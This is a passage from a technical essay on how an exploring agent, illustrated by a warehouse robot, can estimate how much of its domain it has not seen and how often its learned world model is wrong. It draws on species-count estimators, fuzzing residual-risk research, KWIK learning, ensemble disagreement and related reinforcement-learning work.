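The standard way to estimate the number of unseen situations from one log is named after the statistician Anne Chao. Let λ = np be the number of visits that a situation should get in n steps. When p is small, the robot misses the situation with probability close to e^(−λ), meets it once with probability λe^(−λ), and meets it twice with probability λ²e^(−λ)/2. Summing each of these over all situations gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂, the numbers of situations met never, once and twice. A general inequality about sums, the Cauchy–Schwarz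 inequality, says that

(Σ λe^(−λ))² ≤ (Σ e^(−λ)) × (Σ λ²e^(−λ))

In terms of the expected counts, this is f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂, and therefore

f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

For the warehouse, this gives 1,000²/(2 × 800) = 625, which is only a lower bound on the true number, 3,000. An example of a warehouse that would produce this log shows why the gap is so large. Suppose the robot visits 4,529 busy situations about ten times each on average and 3,096 quieter ones 1.6 times each on average, and practically never reaches the remaining 2,375. By chance, it will miss about 625 of the quieter situations, meet about 1,000 of them once and meet about 800 twice. Chao's formula gives an estimate of 625 because the other 2,375 unseen situations don't affect any of the counts. The 625 also account for the whole 2 percent of missing mass (625 × 1.6/50,000).

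The robot can therefore conclude that the warehouse probably has at least 7,625 situations. But to calculate a lower bound on F, it needs an upper bound on the number of situations, and it can't get one from the log because there could always be more situations too rare to have shown up. If it took 7,625 as the total, it would estimate its coverage at 92 percent instead of 70.

Another method compares the lists of two explorers. It is called the Lincoln index, after Frederick Lincoln, who described it in 1930 as a way of counting wildfowl. Suppose two robots explore a storeroom separately. One records 120 situations and the other 90, and 60 are on both lists. The second robot has found 60 of the first one's 120, or half. If it was just as likely to find those as any others, it has found half of everything, so the storeroom has 180 situations:

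N = (120 × 90) / 60 = 180

Together the robots have listed 150, which leaves 30 unseen.

The estimate assumes that the two robots explore independently. Suppose the storeroom has another 70 situations at the top of a ramp that both robots avoid. Their lists and the estimate stay the same, but the true number is now 250. Two robots of the same design are likely to avoid the same things, and two runs by one robot are even more likely to. If the robots instead divide the storeroom between them, their lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. If the lists don't overlap at all, the formula divides by zero.

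### Steps that depend on earlier steps

The situations a robot meets aren't independent draws, because where it is now limits where it can be next. This can make the Good–Turing estimate badly wrong. For example, if the robot recorded every situation twice before moving on, no situation would appear exactly once in its log, and the estimate would be zero however much of the warehouse it had missed.

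Pananjady and colleagues analyse a less extreme case. At each step, an agent stays where it is with probability 1 − p and otherwise jumps to a random situation in a very large domain. A situation can occur only once in the log if the agent jumped to it, so the expected estimate is at most p. If p is 1 percent, the estimate will average 1 percent or less, even when the agent has missed at least three quarters of the domain. A longer log doesn't correct this underestimate if the domain is large enough relative to the log.

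Their remedy is to remove each step together with a window of neighbouring steps, and check whether the situation at that step occurs in the rest of the log. The window has to be longer than the *mixing time*, which is roughly how many steps it takes before an agent's starting point stops affecting where it is likely to be. The mean squared error is then of the order of the mixing time divided by the number of steps in the log, whatever the size of the domain. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, the warehouse robot's typical error would be about 3 percentage points with a mixing time of 50 steps, and about 32 with a mixing time of 5,000.

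So the robot needs to know how quickly it moves around the whole warehouse, which is hard to judge from one part of it. If it spends months in the east wing before first going west, its log will look well mixed until it leaves. The figures of 2 and 6.1 percent above are reliable only if its steps are close to independent.

### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers have made more practical use of these estimators than builders of exploring robots have. A *fuzzer* tests other software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. It may run for weeks without finding a bug, and the testers have to decide whether to stop. The *residual risk* is the probability that the next input would reveal a bug.

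Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing as a search for species, where each piece of the program's code that an input can run counts as one species. Code that has run only once corresponds to the 118 butterfly species that Corbet caught only once. A bug that has never appeared is also an undiscovered species, so the probability of discovering any new species is at least as high as the probability of finding a bug. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives this as the reason the Good–Turing estimate is an upper bound on the risk when no error has appeared.

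The bound can be much too high, because one input runs many pieces of code. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program with a rarely used branch that runs about 1,000 pieces of code in sequence. On the hundredth test, an input enters the branch for the first time, and the number of pieces seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate of a probability then goes from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme build on a method by Ma and Chao that counts the tests containing at least one piece of code seen in no other test. That count rises from two to three, so the new estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. On eight real programs, the new estimator's median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's.

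An exploring robot could use this method when its steps depend on each other. Suppose its 50,000 steps were 500 trips of 100 steps, all starting from the same dock and following the same routine. The trips are then independent of each other. If 150 of them each included a situation that occurred on no other trip, the chance that the next trip will include something new is about 30 percent.

### Agents that choose where to look

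Most modern fuzzers are "greybox" fuzzers, which record which inputs reached new code and concentrate on variations of them. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk for these fuzzers, a problem they call *adaptive bias*. A greybox fuzzer's chance of finding a particular error rises as it adapts, so an estimate based on its past results understates its current chance of finding that error. An engineer who relied on the standard estimate might stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the permitted level of risk.

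A curious robot has the same problem, since it also uses what it has seen to decide where to go next. In fuzzing, adaptive search makes the Good–Turing estimate too low, while pieces of code that run together push it up, so no fixed correction will handle both biases.

Estimates of the total amount of reachable code also tend to be too low. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed remedy, which is to keep fuzzing until f₁ falls to f₂. From then on, according to the proposal, f₁ is an upper limit on the number of pieces still unseen, which would be the kind of limit the robot lacks. There is a proof for the case where all species are equally common, and the rule's proponents expect it to hold for most real programs. Attanayake and colleagues plan to test it on artificial programs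 whose reachable code they know in full, but they have published only the study's design so far.

The rule would fail in the warehouse arrangement above. After 62,500 steps, f₁ and f₂ would both be about 840, but about 2,800 situations would still be unseen, most of them among the 2,375 that the robot practically never reaches. Whether real programs contain much code that is practically never reached has to be measured, and the answer for programs may not apply to warehouses or to Mars.

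An agent that chooses where to look can avoid some of the bias by keeping a separate record for each source it samples. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) adapts the Good–Turing estimate to an agent that decides which of several sources to sample next, and gives an error bound that holds for any distribution. The warehouse robot could treat each aisle as a source, so that its preference for one aisle wouldn't distort its estimate for another. But each estimate would rest on less data. For an aisle where the robot had taken 500 steps, McAllester and Schapire's margin would be 41 percentage points instead of 4.1.

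### New routines and closed doors

Suppose the robot's owners give it a new delivery route after it makes its estimate. The 2 percent figure applies to the old routine, and how well it still holds depends on how much the new one differs. If the probability of any set of situations differs by at most 10 percentage points between the two routines, the missing mass under the new routine is at most 12 percent. But to calculate that difference, the robot has to predict where the new route will take it, and its model has no entries for places it has never been.

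Now suppose the warehouse also has a wing with 5,000 situations, behind a door the robot never opens. With blanks still scoring zero, the overall accuracy F falls from 0.665 to 6,650/15,000, or 0.443, but the robot's log does not change. The Good–Turing estimate for the next step is still right, because the robot has no chance of entering the wing on that step. Chao's lower bound still holds, but it is now even further below the true number of situations. The Lincoln index does not help either, because if two robots both leave the door shut, their logs can overlap only on situations outside the wing.

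If the robot has seen the door, it has a reason to distrust its estimates, and it can try opening the door. It's worse off if it doesn't know that it can open doors.

### Possibilities the agent has no concept of

In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) study a Markov decision process (MDP) in which the agent doesn't know all the actions available to it but suspects that there are more. They give the agent an extra action, called *explore*, which may reveal a new action. For a robot, exploring might mean trying random sequences of movements until one does something useful, while for a chess player it means thinking.

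Let D(1, t) be the probability that the t-th attempt succeeds when there is one action left to find and all earlier attempts have failed. This probability may rise with t, as when someone looking for a phone's power button rules out places, or fall, as when a mathematician looking for a proof runs out of obvious ideas. Halpern and colleagues prove that if D(1, t) is always below 1 and the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … is finite, no algorithm can guarantee that the agent will learn to act nearly as well as possible. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm URMAX can guarantee this, although it may take exponentially long.

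In their example of a finite sum, D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The chance that t attempts all fail is

(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

This is always more than one half, so the agent will probably never find the action, however long it tries. Knowing that exactly one action is missing and what reward it would bring doesn't help.

If instead D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1), the sum is infinite and the chance that t attempts all fail is 1/(t + 1). After 999 failures, the agent then has very good evidence that there is nothing left to find, since it would have missed an undiscovered action only one time in a thousand. With the previous D, the same 999 failures are almost no evidence, since the agent would have missed such an action half the time. An agent can therefore interpret its failures only if it already knows how D behaves, and URMAX requires D as an input.

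The number of missing actions can matter too. Halpern and colleagues normally assume that actions are no harder to find when more of them are missing, but they also describe a case where the chance of success on attempt t with j actions missing is 1/(t + j). In that case, an agent that has failed t times while 9t actions are missing had a 90 percent chance of failing every time, so a long run of failures doesn't show that little is missing. If the agent knows that at most 100 actions are missing, 1,900 attempts are enough to give it at least a 95 percent chance of finding one if any are missing. But the agent can't get this maximum from its own record, just as it can't get a maximum for the size of the warehouse.

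Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, let the agent get such information from someone else. In their example, the agent is a barley farmer who thinks it knows the best grain and fertiliser to use. One year the crops come up deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus has infected them, that it spreads in hot weather, and that fungicide would have prevented the infection. The farmer had no concept of the fungus and did not know it could apply fungicide. Innes and colleagues think the farmer was unlikely to discover either by planting more barley.

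Their agent can add new variables and actions to its model and revise its beliefs about what causes what. It adds complexity only when the evidence requires it, and keeps as much of the old model as it can. In simulations on randomly generated problems, it learned the best policy even when it started unaware of factors critical to success. But it had help from an expert who knew the whole problem and always gave honest, relevant advice. The agent's initial concepts were also incomplete but never wrong, so it never had to give one up.

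New concepts change how large the agent takes the domain to be. Suppose the farmer distinguished 1,000 combinations of grain, fertiliser, soil and rain, and had tried 900 of them. It now adds temperature (hot or mild) and fungicide (applied or not), which makes 4,000 combinations. Under the assumptions of Innes and colleagues, it can infer that it never applied fungicide, but it can't observe the temperature in past years. Its old harvests therefore cover at least 900 and at most 1,800 of the 4,000 combinations, so its coverage has fallen from 90 percent to between 22.5 and 45 percent.

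## Estimating how often the model is wrong where the agent has been

An agent that knew its coverage exactly would still need e, the share of its stored predictions that are wrong. In the warehouse e is 5 percent, but the robot doesn't know that. It can estimate e by going back to some situations it has met and trying them again.

### Fresh tests

The robot first stops changing its table, so its predictions are fixed. It then draws 1,000 of its 7,000 situations at random, goes to each one, takes the action and compares the result with the prediction. We assume that it now checks each reading against what it finds on the next step, and that this makes its test readings reliable. If 50 of the 1,000 predictions fail, it estimates e at 5 percent.

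An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far off this estimate is likely to be. Let Xᵢ be 1 if test i fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let ê be the share of the n tests that fail. For any positive numbers t and λ, Markov's inequality gives

P(ê − e ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λnt) × E[e^(λΣ(Xᵢ − e))]

(In e^(…), e is the base of natural logarithms. Everywhere else it is the error rate.) If the tests are independent, the expectation is a product of n factors, one for each test. Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most e^(λ²/8). The right-hand side is therefore at most e^(−λnt + nλ²/8), which is smallest when λ = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²). The same limit holds for estimates that are too low, so

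P(|ê − e| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)), or 0.043 for 1,000 tests. The robot can be 95 percent confident that e is within 4.3 percentage points of 5 percent, or between 0.7 and 9.3 percent. The interval is wide because it has to work for every possible error rate, including 50 percent, where test results vary most. The usual approximation based on the normal distribution gives a margin of about 1.4 points.

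If no test fails, the robot can set a much lower limit. If the error rate is e, all n tests succeed with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent once e exceeds about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the robot could be 95 percent confident that at most 0.3 percent of its entries are wrong. In a larger domain, showing that e is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 tests without a failure.

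The random draw gives equal weight to every situation the robot has met. If the robot instead tested whatever came up on its ordinary rounds, it would estimate the error rate weighted by visits, which is at most about 2.9 percent.

The robot can also correct the 50 entries that failed. Its best estimate is still that 5 percent of the 6,000 untested entries, or 300, are wrong, so e falls to about 4.3 percent. To confirm the improvement, it would have to draw new situations, since it has already corrected every error it found in the old ones.

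### What makes the interval wrong

Comparing the table with the log would be easier, but it would reveal none of the errors in the 1,000 entries for situations that the robot met once. The robot copied those entries from the log, so they all match it, including the 200 that are wrong. Learned models that don't simply copy their data have a milder form of the same problem. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt a model that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot and trained it on eight of ten recorded episodes. The model's relative error one step ahead was 0.075 on those eight episodes and 0.12 on the other two.

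Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model that the agent fixed before the tests. If the agent used the results to choose the best of N models, the limit has to hold for all N at once. The chance that it fails for at least one of them is at most N times the chance for a single model, so the error rate may exceed the measured one by up to

√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

with confidence 1 − δ. Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models*, use this argument for models that a computer stores with limited precision. If a model has p parameters of B bits each, N is at most 2^(Bp). For a single 32-bit parameter and 1,000 tests, the margin at 95 percent confidence is 11 points, compared with 3.9 for a model fixed in advance. For 1,000 such parameters, it exceeds 100 points and is useless. Fresh tests avoid this cost because the number of parameters doesn't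 matter once the model is fixed.

The tests must also be independent. Suppose the robot skips the random draw and checks its predictions as it travels. If it is in an aisle where it misread a lot of results, it will find many failures in a row, and they won't be typical of the warehouse. Metakalard and colleagues deal with this by using only observations that are *a* steps apart, so that *n* steps count as *n*/*a* tests. The spacing must be long enough that the remaining observations are nearly independent.

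They tried this on a simulated series of 200,000 numbers in which each one depended on the one before. The smallest spacing that worked was 17, which left 11,764 observations. The model's average squared error was about 0.98, almost all of it noise that no model could have predicted, and the method guaranteed that the true figure was at most 1.7. An older method, which divides the series into blocks and uses every other block, guaranteed only that it was at most 4.4.

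If the warehouse robot needed a spacing of 50 steps, a fresh log of 50,000 steps would count as about 1,000 independent tests, and the margin would again be about 4.3 points. With a spacing of 5,000 steps, the log would count as only ten tests, and the margin would be 43 points. Singh similarly treated 10,000 rows of recorded movement as only 20 independent trajectories of 400 steps.

Petreczky, Leth and colleagues (2026), in *From PAC bounds on the generalization error to PAC bounds*, prove that the gap between a learned model's true error and its error on the data shrinks at least as fast as ln N/√N, where N is the number of observations in a single series. They assume that all quantities stay within fixed limits and that the effect of the starting state dies out exponentially. Under further conditions, they also bound the distance between the learned parameters and the true ones, but this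 bound shrinks only as √(ln N)/N^(1/4). Ignoring the logarithms, making the bound ten times smaller takes 100 times as much data for the error gap and 10,000 times as much for the parameters. An agent can therefore predict well under its present routine long before it has enough data for these bounds to guarantee that its parameters are close to the true ones.

Both guarantees assume that the process generating the data doesn't change. Suppose the warehouse staff move things around, changing the outcome in up to 1 percent of situations each week, and the robot makes 100 tests a week. With only the last week's tests, its margin is almost 14 points. Using a whole year's tests reduces the margin to 1.9 points, but those tests are on average 26 weeks old, so e may have risen by 26 points since then. Using the last six weeks' tests is a reasonable compromise, with a margin of 5.5 points plus up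 to 3 points for changes since the tests were made.

A final problem is that the robot may not know where it is. In the example, it always recognises its situation, but suppose two aisles look the same and it takes them for one. Turning left at the end leads to the loading bay in one aisle and to a storeroom that looks just like the bay in the other. The robot predicts that it will reach the bay, sees what it expected and counts the test as a success, even when it is in the storeroom. More tests don't help, because the same confusion affects both the prediction and the reading of the result.

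### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

An agent can't use an overall error rate to decide whether to trust a particular entry. In *Knows What It Knows* (2008), Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh described KWIK learners, which have to make this decision for every prediction.

The learner starts with a set of hypotheses. At each step it receives an input, such as a situation, and either predicts the output or answers "I don't know". It sees the outcome, possibly with noise, only when it answers "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction it makes must be within ε of the truth, so a single bad prediction makes the whole run fail. It may answer "I don't know" only a limited number of times, because otherwise it could succeed by never predicting anything. The limit depends on ε, δ and the size of the problem.

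The framework allows inputs in any order, even one chosen by an opponent, so it suits exploration, where what an agent encounters depends on its earlier actions. The interval from the fresh tests, by contrast, relies on a random draw.

One of their examples is a learner that estimates the probability that a biased coin will land heads. It answers "I don't know" for the first k tosses and then gives the share of heads it has seen. By Hoeffding's inequality, k = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses are enough for the estimate to be within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, 738 tosses are enough.

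When there is no noise, the learner can instead keep a list of all the hypotheses that fit what it has seen. It predicts only when they all agree, and otherwise answers "I don't know". Each time it gives that answer, the outcome rules out at least one hypothesis, because they disagreed. If it started with N hypotheses, it will answer "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

The warehouse robot's table doesn't meet the KWIK standard, because the robot makes a prediction after a single reading and a fifth of those predictions are wrong. Suppose each reading is wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and the robot waits for k readings of a situation and then predicts the majority reading. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−0.18k). With 68 readings, this is less than 5 in a million, so the chance of any wrong prediction among 10,000 situations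 is less than 5 percent. But the robot may have to answer "I don't know" 680,000 times before it can make predictions everywhere. Its 50,000 steps so far would be enough for 68 readings of at most 735 situations.

The robot needs an upper limit on the number of situations to calculate the figure of 68 readings, and it doesn't have one. It can guess high, though, because a generous limit adds few readings. If it allowed for 100,000 situations, it would need only 81 readings for each.

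Earlier exploration algorithms separated what the agent knows from what it doesn't. Kearns and Singh's E³ ("Explicit Explore or Exploit") counts a state as *known* once the agent has tried each action there often enough to estimate the results accurately. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least. In a known state, it plans either to collect rewards among the known states or to reach an unknown one. R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, uses only one kind of plan. The agent assumes that anything unknown would bring the highest possible reward, so it explores unless it can do nearly as well among the known states. Visit counts are one way to decide when to stop answering "I don't know", and Li, Littman and Walsh's framework allows others, such as learning a rule that covers many states.

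The KWIK guarantee depends on *realizability*, the assumption that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose a door is open on even days and locked on odd ones, but the robot's only hypotheses are that it is always open and that it is always locked. If the robot first tries the door on an even day, it rules out "always locked". From then on it predicts that the door is open, and it is wrong every other day. Under the KWIK protocol it never finds out, because it sees outcomes only after answering "I don't know". If it kept testing its predictions, it would soon rule out "always open" too, which would at least show that something was wrong with its original set of hypotheses.

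### Disagreement among several models

A neural network has too many possible settings for an agent to list all the ones that fit its data. A common substitute is an *ensemble*, a small group of networks that start from different random settings and learn the same task. The agent trusts their predictions where they agree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, measures the disagreement in state s after action a by

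u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖fₘ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

where f₁ to f_M are the predictions of the M networks and μ is their average.

A little algebra shows how this relates to the actual error. If y is the true next state,

(1/M) Σ ‖fₘ − y‖² = ‖μ − y‖² + u

The left-hand side is the average squared error of the individual networks, so u can never exceed it. When the networks disagree, some of them must be wrong. But ‖μ − y‖² can be any size even if they agree perfectly, because they may all be making the same mistake.

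How likely the models are to all be wrong together depends on what they have in common. If five robots explored the warehouse separately and each independently misread a particular result with probability 0.2, all five would be wrong about it about three times in 10,000. Five tables built from one robot's log would share any misreading in it, so they would always agree, and all five would be wrong with probability 0.2.

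Models in an ensemble can also share structure. Singh tested a published ensemble of five models for the four-legged robot, in which 89 percent of each model's parameters are common to all five. The ensemble's disagreement ranked errors by size well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error on predictions of up to 100 steps. But it greatly understated how large the errors were. If the disagreement were an accurate standard deviation, about 68 percent of errors would be smaller than it. Only 16 percent were smaller one step ahead, and 4.6 percent over 100 steps.

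The result over 100 steps was poor partly because the software averaged the five members' predictions at each step and started them all from that average at the next, so their differences could not build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the figure rose from 4.6 to 33 percent. Training completely separate networks also helped, reducing the ratio of error to disagreement over 100 steps by a factor of 1.8 on unseen episodes. Part of that improvement may have come from the separate networks having 3.5 times as many parameters. All these results are for one robot with one gait on flat ground, so the exact factors may not apply elsewhere.

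### Errors that more data will not remove

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble mostly reflects *parameter uncertainty*, which means that several settings of the model are consistent with the data. More data reduces it. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) emphasises a different source of error, *model inadequacy*, in which even the model's best settings are wrong because its form can't express what the domain does. With enough training, every member of an ensemble may reach the same best settings and so make the same wrong predictions.

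Abbas and colleagues suggest training the model to predict a variance along with each outcome, as if the domain were noisy. Training then treats the errors it can't remove as noise, so the predicted variance is high where the model is inadequate.

*Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao et al., 2024) tested this idea in an artificial problem called Go-Right. The agent starts at the left end of a hallway and must take ten steps right, each with a small penalty, to reach the place where it can win a prize. It wins if it arrives just as a status light reaches full brightness. The light follows a fixed pattern in which its next brightness depends on the last two, but the model uses only the current one, so it can never predict the light correctly. Two other lights both come on when the agent wins. The best such model predicts that each will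 come on with probability 1/3, independently of the other, so it predicts only a 1/9 chance of winning. Agents that relied fully on this model did not learn good policies.

An agent that used the predicted variance as a warning did better, but only about as well as one with no model. The status light was uncertain at every step, so the variance was always high and the agent hardly used the model, even for decisions where the light didn't matter.

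The researchers then had the agent imagine 10 or 40 futures from each starting point and measured how much the total rewards varied. This worked well until they increased the number of prize lights from two to ten. The task was the same as before, but the model now gave the agent a 1/3¹⁰ chance of winning, or one in 59,049. An outcome that unlikely adds almost nothing to the variance and rarely appears among 40 imagined futures. The variance therefore almost disappeared even though the model was no better, and agents that relied on it as a warning did worse than an agent with no model.

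Talvitie and colleagues' solution, *bounding-box inference*, ignores the probabilities. At each step it calculates the lowest and highest value that each variable could take according to the model, and uses these to calculate a range for the total reward. If the range is wide, the agent gives the model's prediction less weight. They found that this could reliably support planning with an inadequate model. The range still has to include what really happens, and it would be narrow but wrong if the model gave the prize lights no chance of coming on.

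### Inconsistency between predictions and values

Many agents learn value estimates as well as a model, and the two should be consistent. Suppose the robot estimates the value of a corner of the warehouse as 10. According to its model, the next step from there brings a reward of 1 and leads to a place with an estimated value of 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the corner's value should then be 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. These estimates disagree, so either the model or at least one of the value estimates is wrong.

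Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, proposed a warning sign that the model or value estimates may be wrong, which needs only one model. The agent estimates a state's value directly, then by predicting one step ahead and using the value of the state it reaches, then by predicting two steps ahead, and so on. The inconsistency is the standard deviation of these estimates. If the model and values were correct, all the estimates would be equal.

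The estimates can also be equal when the model is badly wrong. If the robot predicts zero reward everywhere and every value is zero, all its estimates agree, whatever the model predicts about the next state. Some training methods make agreement even less informative. Filos and colleagues note that Dreamer, the forerunner of DreamerV3, learns its values entirely from sequences imagined with its own model, which makes the values consistent with the model. Agreement between them therefore comes partly from the training and is weak evidence about the domain.

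The signal also responds only to errors that affect rewards or values. Filos and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an agent can ignore details that don't affect what it should do. It is a drawback for estimating F, because every misdescription counts toward F.

A world model can predict rewards accurately and still make large errors elsewhere. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compares five sizes of a published world model on a task in which a simulated animal has to run. All five predicted rewards accurately, with errors between 0.03 and 0.09, but they differed widely in how well they predicted the effects of actions on quantities that matter for the task. The largest model was among the best at predicting rewards and the worst at predicting these effects, and it did very badly when used for planning. A check based on rewards would have given no reason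 to distrust it. The comparison covers only one task and five models with the same training recipe, and Vakalis didn't test the inconsistency signal.

### Warning signs away from familiar ground

Disagreement can fail to warn an agent when it is about to do something it hasn't done before, which is when it most needs a warning. Vakalis also studied five versions of another model. The versions started from different random settings but shared the same fixed image-processing network. The rank correlation between their disagreement and their actual error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy for the task, but only 0.027, no better than chance, when the actions were random.

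One remedy is to combine disagreement with a measure of how far a situation is from the training data. This slightly improved the ranking of errors for the model on which Vakalis developed it, but the same formula ranked errors slightly worse than disagreement alone for two other types of model (0.756 against 0.776, and 0.388 against 0.417). Disagreement was still informative for these two types, so it doesn't always fail, but an agent can't assume that a correction developed for one model will work for another.

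An agent can't use average error alone to choose the safer of two world models. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compares several types of world model in a navigation task. Over ten steps, an ensemble had an average squared error of about 0.90, compared with about 1.18 for a "residual" model. But the agent collided in 36 to 40 percent of episodes when it planned with the ensemble and in 16 to 20 percent when it planned with the residual model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement, since the models differed in other ways.

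*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, a method that uses an ensemble of seven networks to define a "sufficiently certain" set of situations, in which the uncertainty due to the agent's limited knowledge is below a threshold. The agent also learns a safety filter that changes its actions to avoid failures and situations outside this set. As the agent collects more data, the set grows and the filter becomes less restrictive. The set plays the same role as the known states in E³, but it depends on agreement among the networks and has no comparable proof of accuracy.

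Eisele and colleagues checked this accuracy in a simulator of CartPole, a task in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced while moving along a track. They took the models from the first five rounds of one training run and made two grids of 6,561 states each. In every state, they tried the same 32 actions in both the model and the simulator. Within the sufficiently certain set, every prediction was within 0.01 of the true next state. The set was conservative, because the models were equally accurate in a considerably larger area.

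This is good evidence for CartPole, but the grids cover only a small part of its possible states. In one grid the pole was always upright and at rest, and in the other the cart was always at rest in the centre of the track. The researchers also tested their method on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables instead of four, but they don't report an accuracy check for it. They could make the check for CartPole only because they had the simulator, which an agent learning by exploring would not have.

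An agent without a simulator can do something similar by using a warning sign to sort its predictions into groups, then running fresh tests on a random sample from each group. The warehouse robot could sort them by number of visits. If it tests 600 of the 1,000 situations it has met once, about 120 predictions will fail, an error rate of 20 percent with a margin of 5.5 points. If it tests 400 of the other 6,000 situations, about 10 will fail, a rate of 2.5 percent with a margin of 6.8 points. The two intervals don't overlap, so the robot has good reason to trust the second group more. The weighted average, (1,000 × 0.20 + 6,000 × 0.025)/7,000, is again 5 percent.

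Singh similarly used measured errors to correct the scale of the ensemble's disagreement. For each prediction length, he calculated from nine episodes how much to increase the disagreement, then tested the result on the tenth. After the correction, the share of errors within one standard deviation was close to the correct 68 percent. But at 100 steps, only 84 percent of errors were within two standard deviations instead of the correct 95 percent, so the corrected disagreement still underestimated how common very large errors were. When he tested his own models on episodes outside their training data, the correction was accurate in only 72 of 180 cases.

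## What success at tasks reveals about the model

An agent might also judge its model by results. If the warehouse robot has delivered every parcel for a year, one could argue as follows:

1. The robot reaches its goals.
2. An agent can reach such goals only if it accurately predicts what its actions will do.
3. Therefore, the robot's model is accurate.

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby tried to establish something like the second premise in 1970 with their "good regulator" theorem, usually summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the theorem proves much less. Under strong assumptions, it shows that the best regulator always acts the same way in the same state, so even a regulator that did the same thing in every state would count as a "model". The 2025 paper's own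 theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals, and it defines a model as the probabilities of the next state.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The theorem applies to a Markov decision process with finitely many states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities and no rewards. The agent can get from any state to any other, always sees which state it is in, and chooses its actions deterministically.

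Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, which the agent must reach now, on the next step or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Since luck affects some goals, the theorem requires the agent's chance of success to be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, for every goal up to a given depth. The failure rate δ is a form of *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible performance.

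Suppose a gate jams with probability p each time the agent pushes it. An examiner offers the agent a choice of two bets on the next n pushes. Before the first push, the agent presses a green button to bet that the gate will jam at most k times, or a red button to bet that it will jam more than k times. The examiner asks which button the agent would press for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the chance of at most two jams is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65. The best agent therefore presses red up to k = 2 and green from k = 3, and dividing this switch point by n gives 3/10, the correct probability. An agent with δ = 0.5 may take the worse bet if its chance of winning is at least half that of the better one. It could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the examiner's estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

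The general bound takes a few lines. Let X be the number of jams, which has mean np and variance np(1 − p), and let k* be the value at which the agent switches to green. It still pressed red at k* − 1, so

P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ) P(X < k*), and therefore P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

If k* exceeds the mean by d, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives

P(X ≥ k*) ≤ 1 / (1 + d²/(np(1 − p)))

Together these imply that d² is at most np(1 − p)/(1 − δ). The same argument applies if k* is below the mean, so

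|k*/n − p| ≤ √(p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)))

A bet on n pushes has a depth of 2n + 1, because the agent presses a button once, then pushes the gate and gets a result n times. For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.20 with 10 pushes and 0.02 with 1,000. An agent with δ = 0.9 may do only a tenth as well as possible, but it still reveals p to within 0.05 if it maintains that level in bets on 1,000 pushes.

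An agent that succeeds at its tasks can still be ignorant of rare events. If a gate jams once in a thousand pushes, the best agent bets on no jams in 100 pushes, just as it would if the gate never jammed. Success at goals that concern only the next step reveals nothing about the probabilities of an action's outcomes. If two levers open a gate with equal probability, an agent that has to open it immediately can pull either one, whether that probability is 1 percent or 99 percent.

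### What the first premise requires

In the warehouse, every transition has probability 0 or 1, so the bound is zero for any δ below 1. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions there must make choices that imply a perfect model. Suppose the robot has recorded a locked door as open. The examiner asks it either to press green and then fail to get through the door, or to press red and then get through. The robot presses red and is certain to fail. It would be certain to fail a similar goal for each of its 350 wrong entries.

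The argument therefore works only if its first premise is very strong. A robot that can reach every such goal has an accurate model, but showing that it can is about as hard as checking the model entry by entry.

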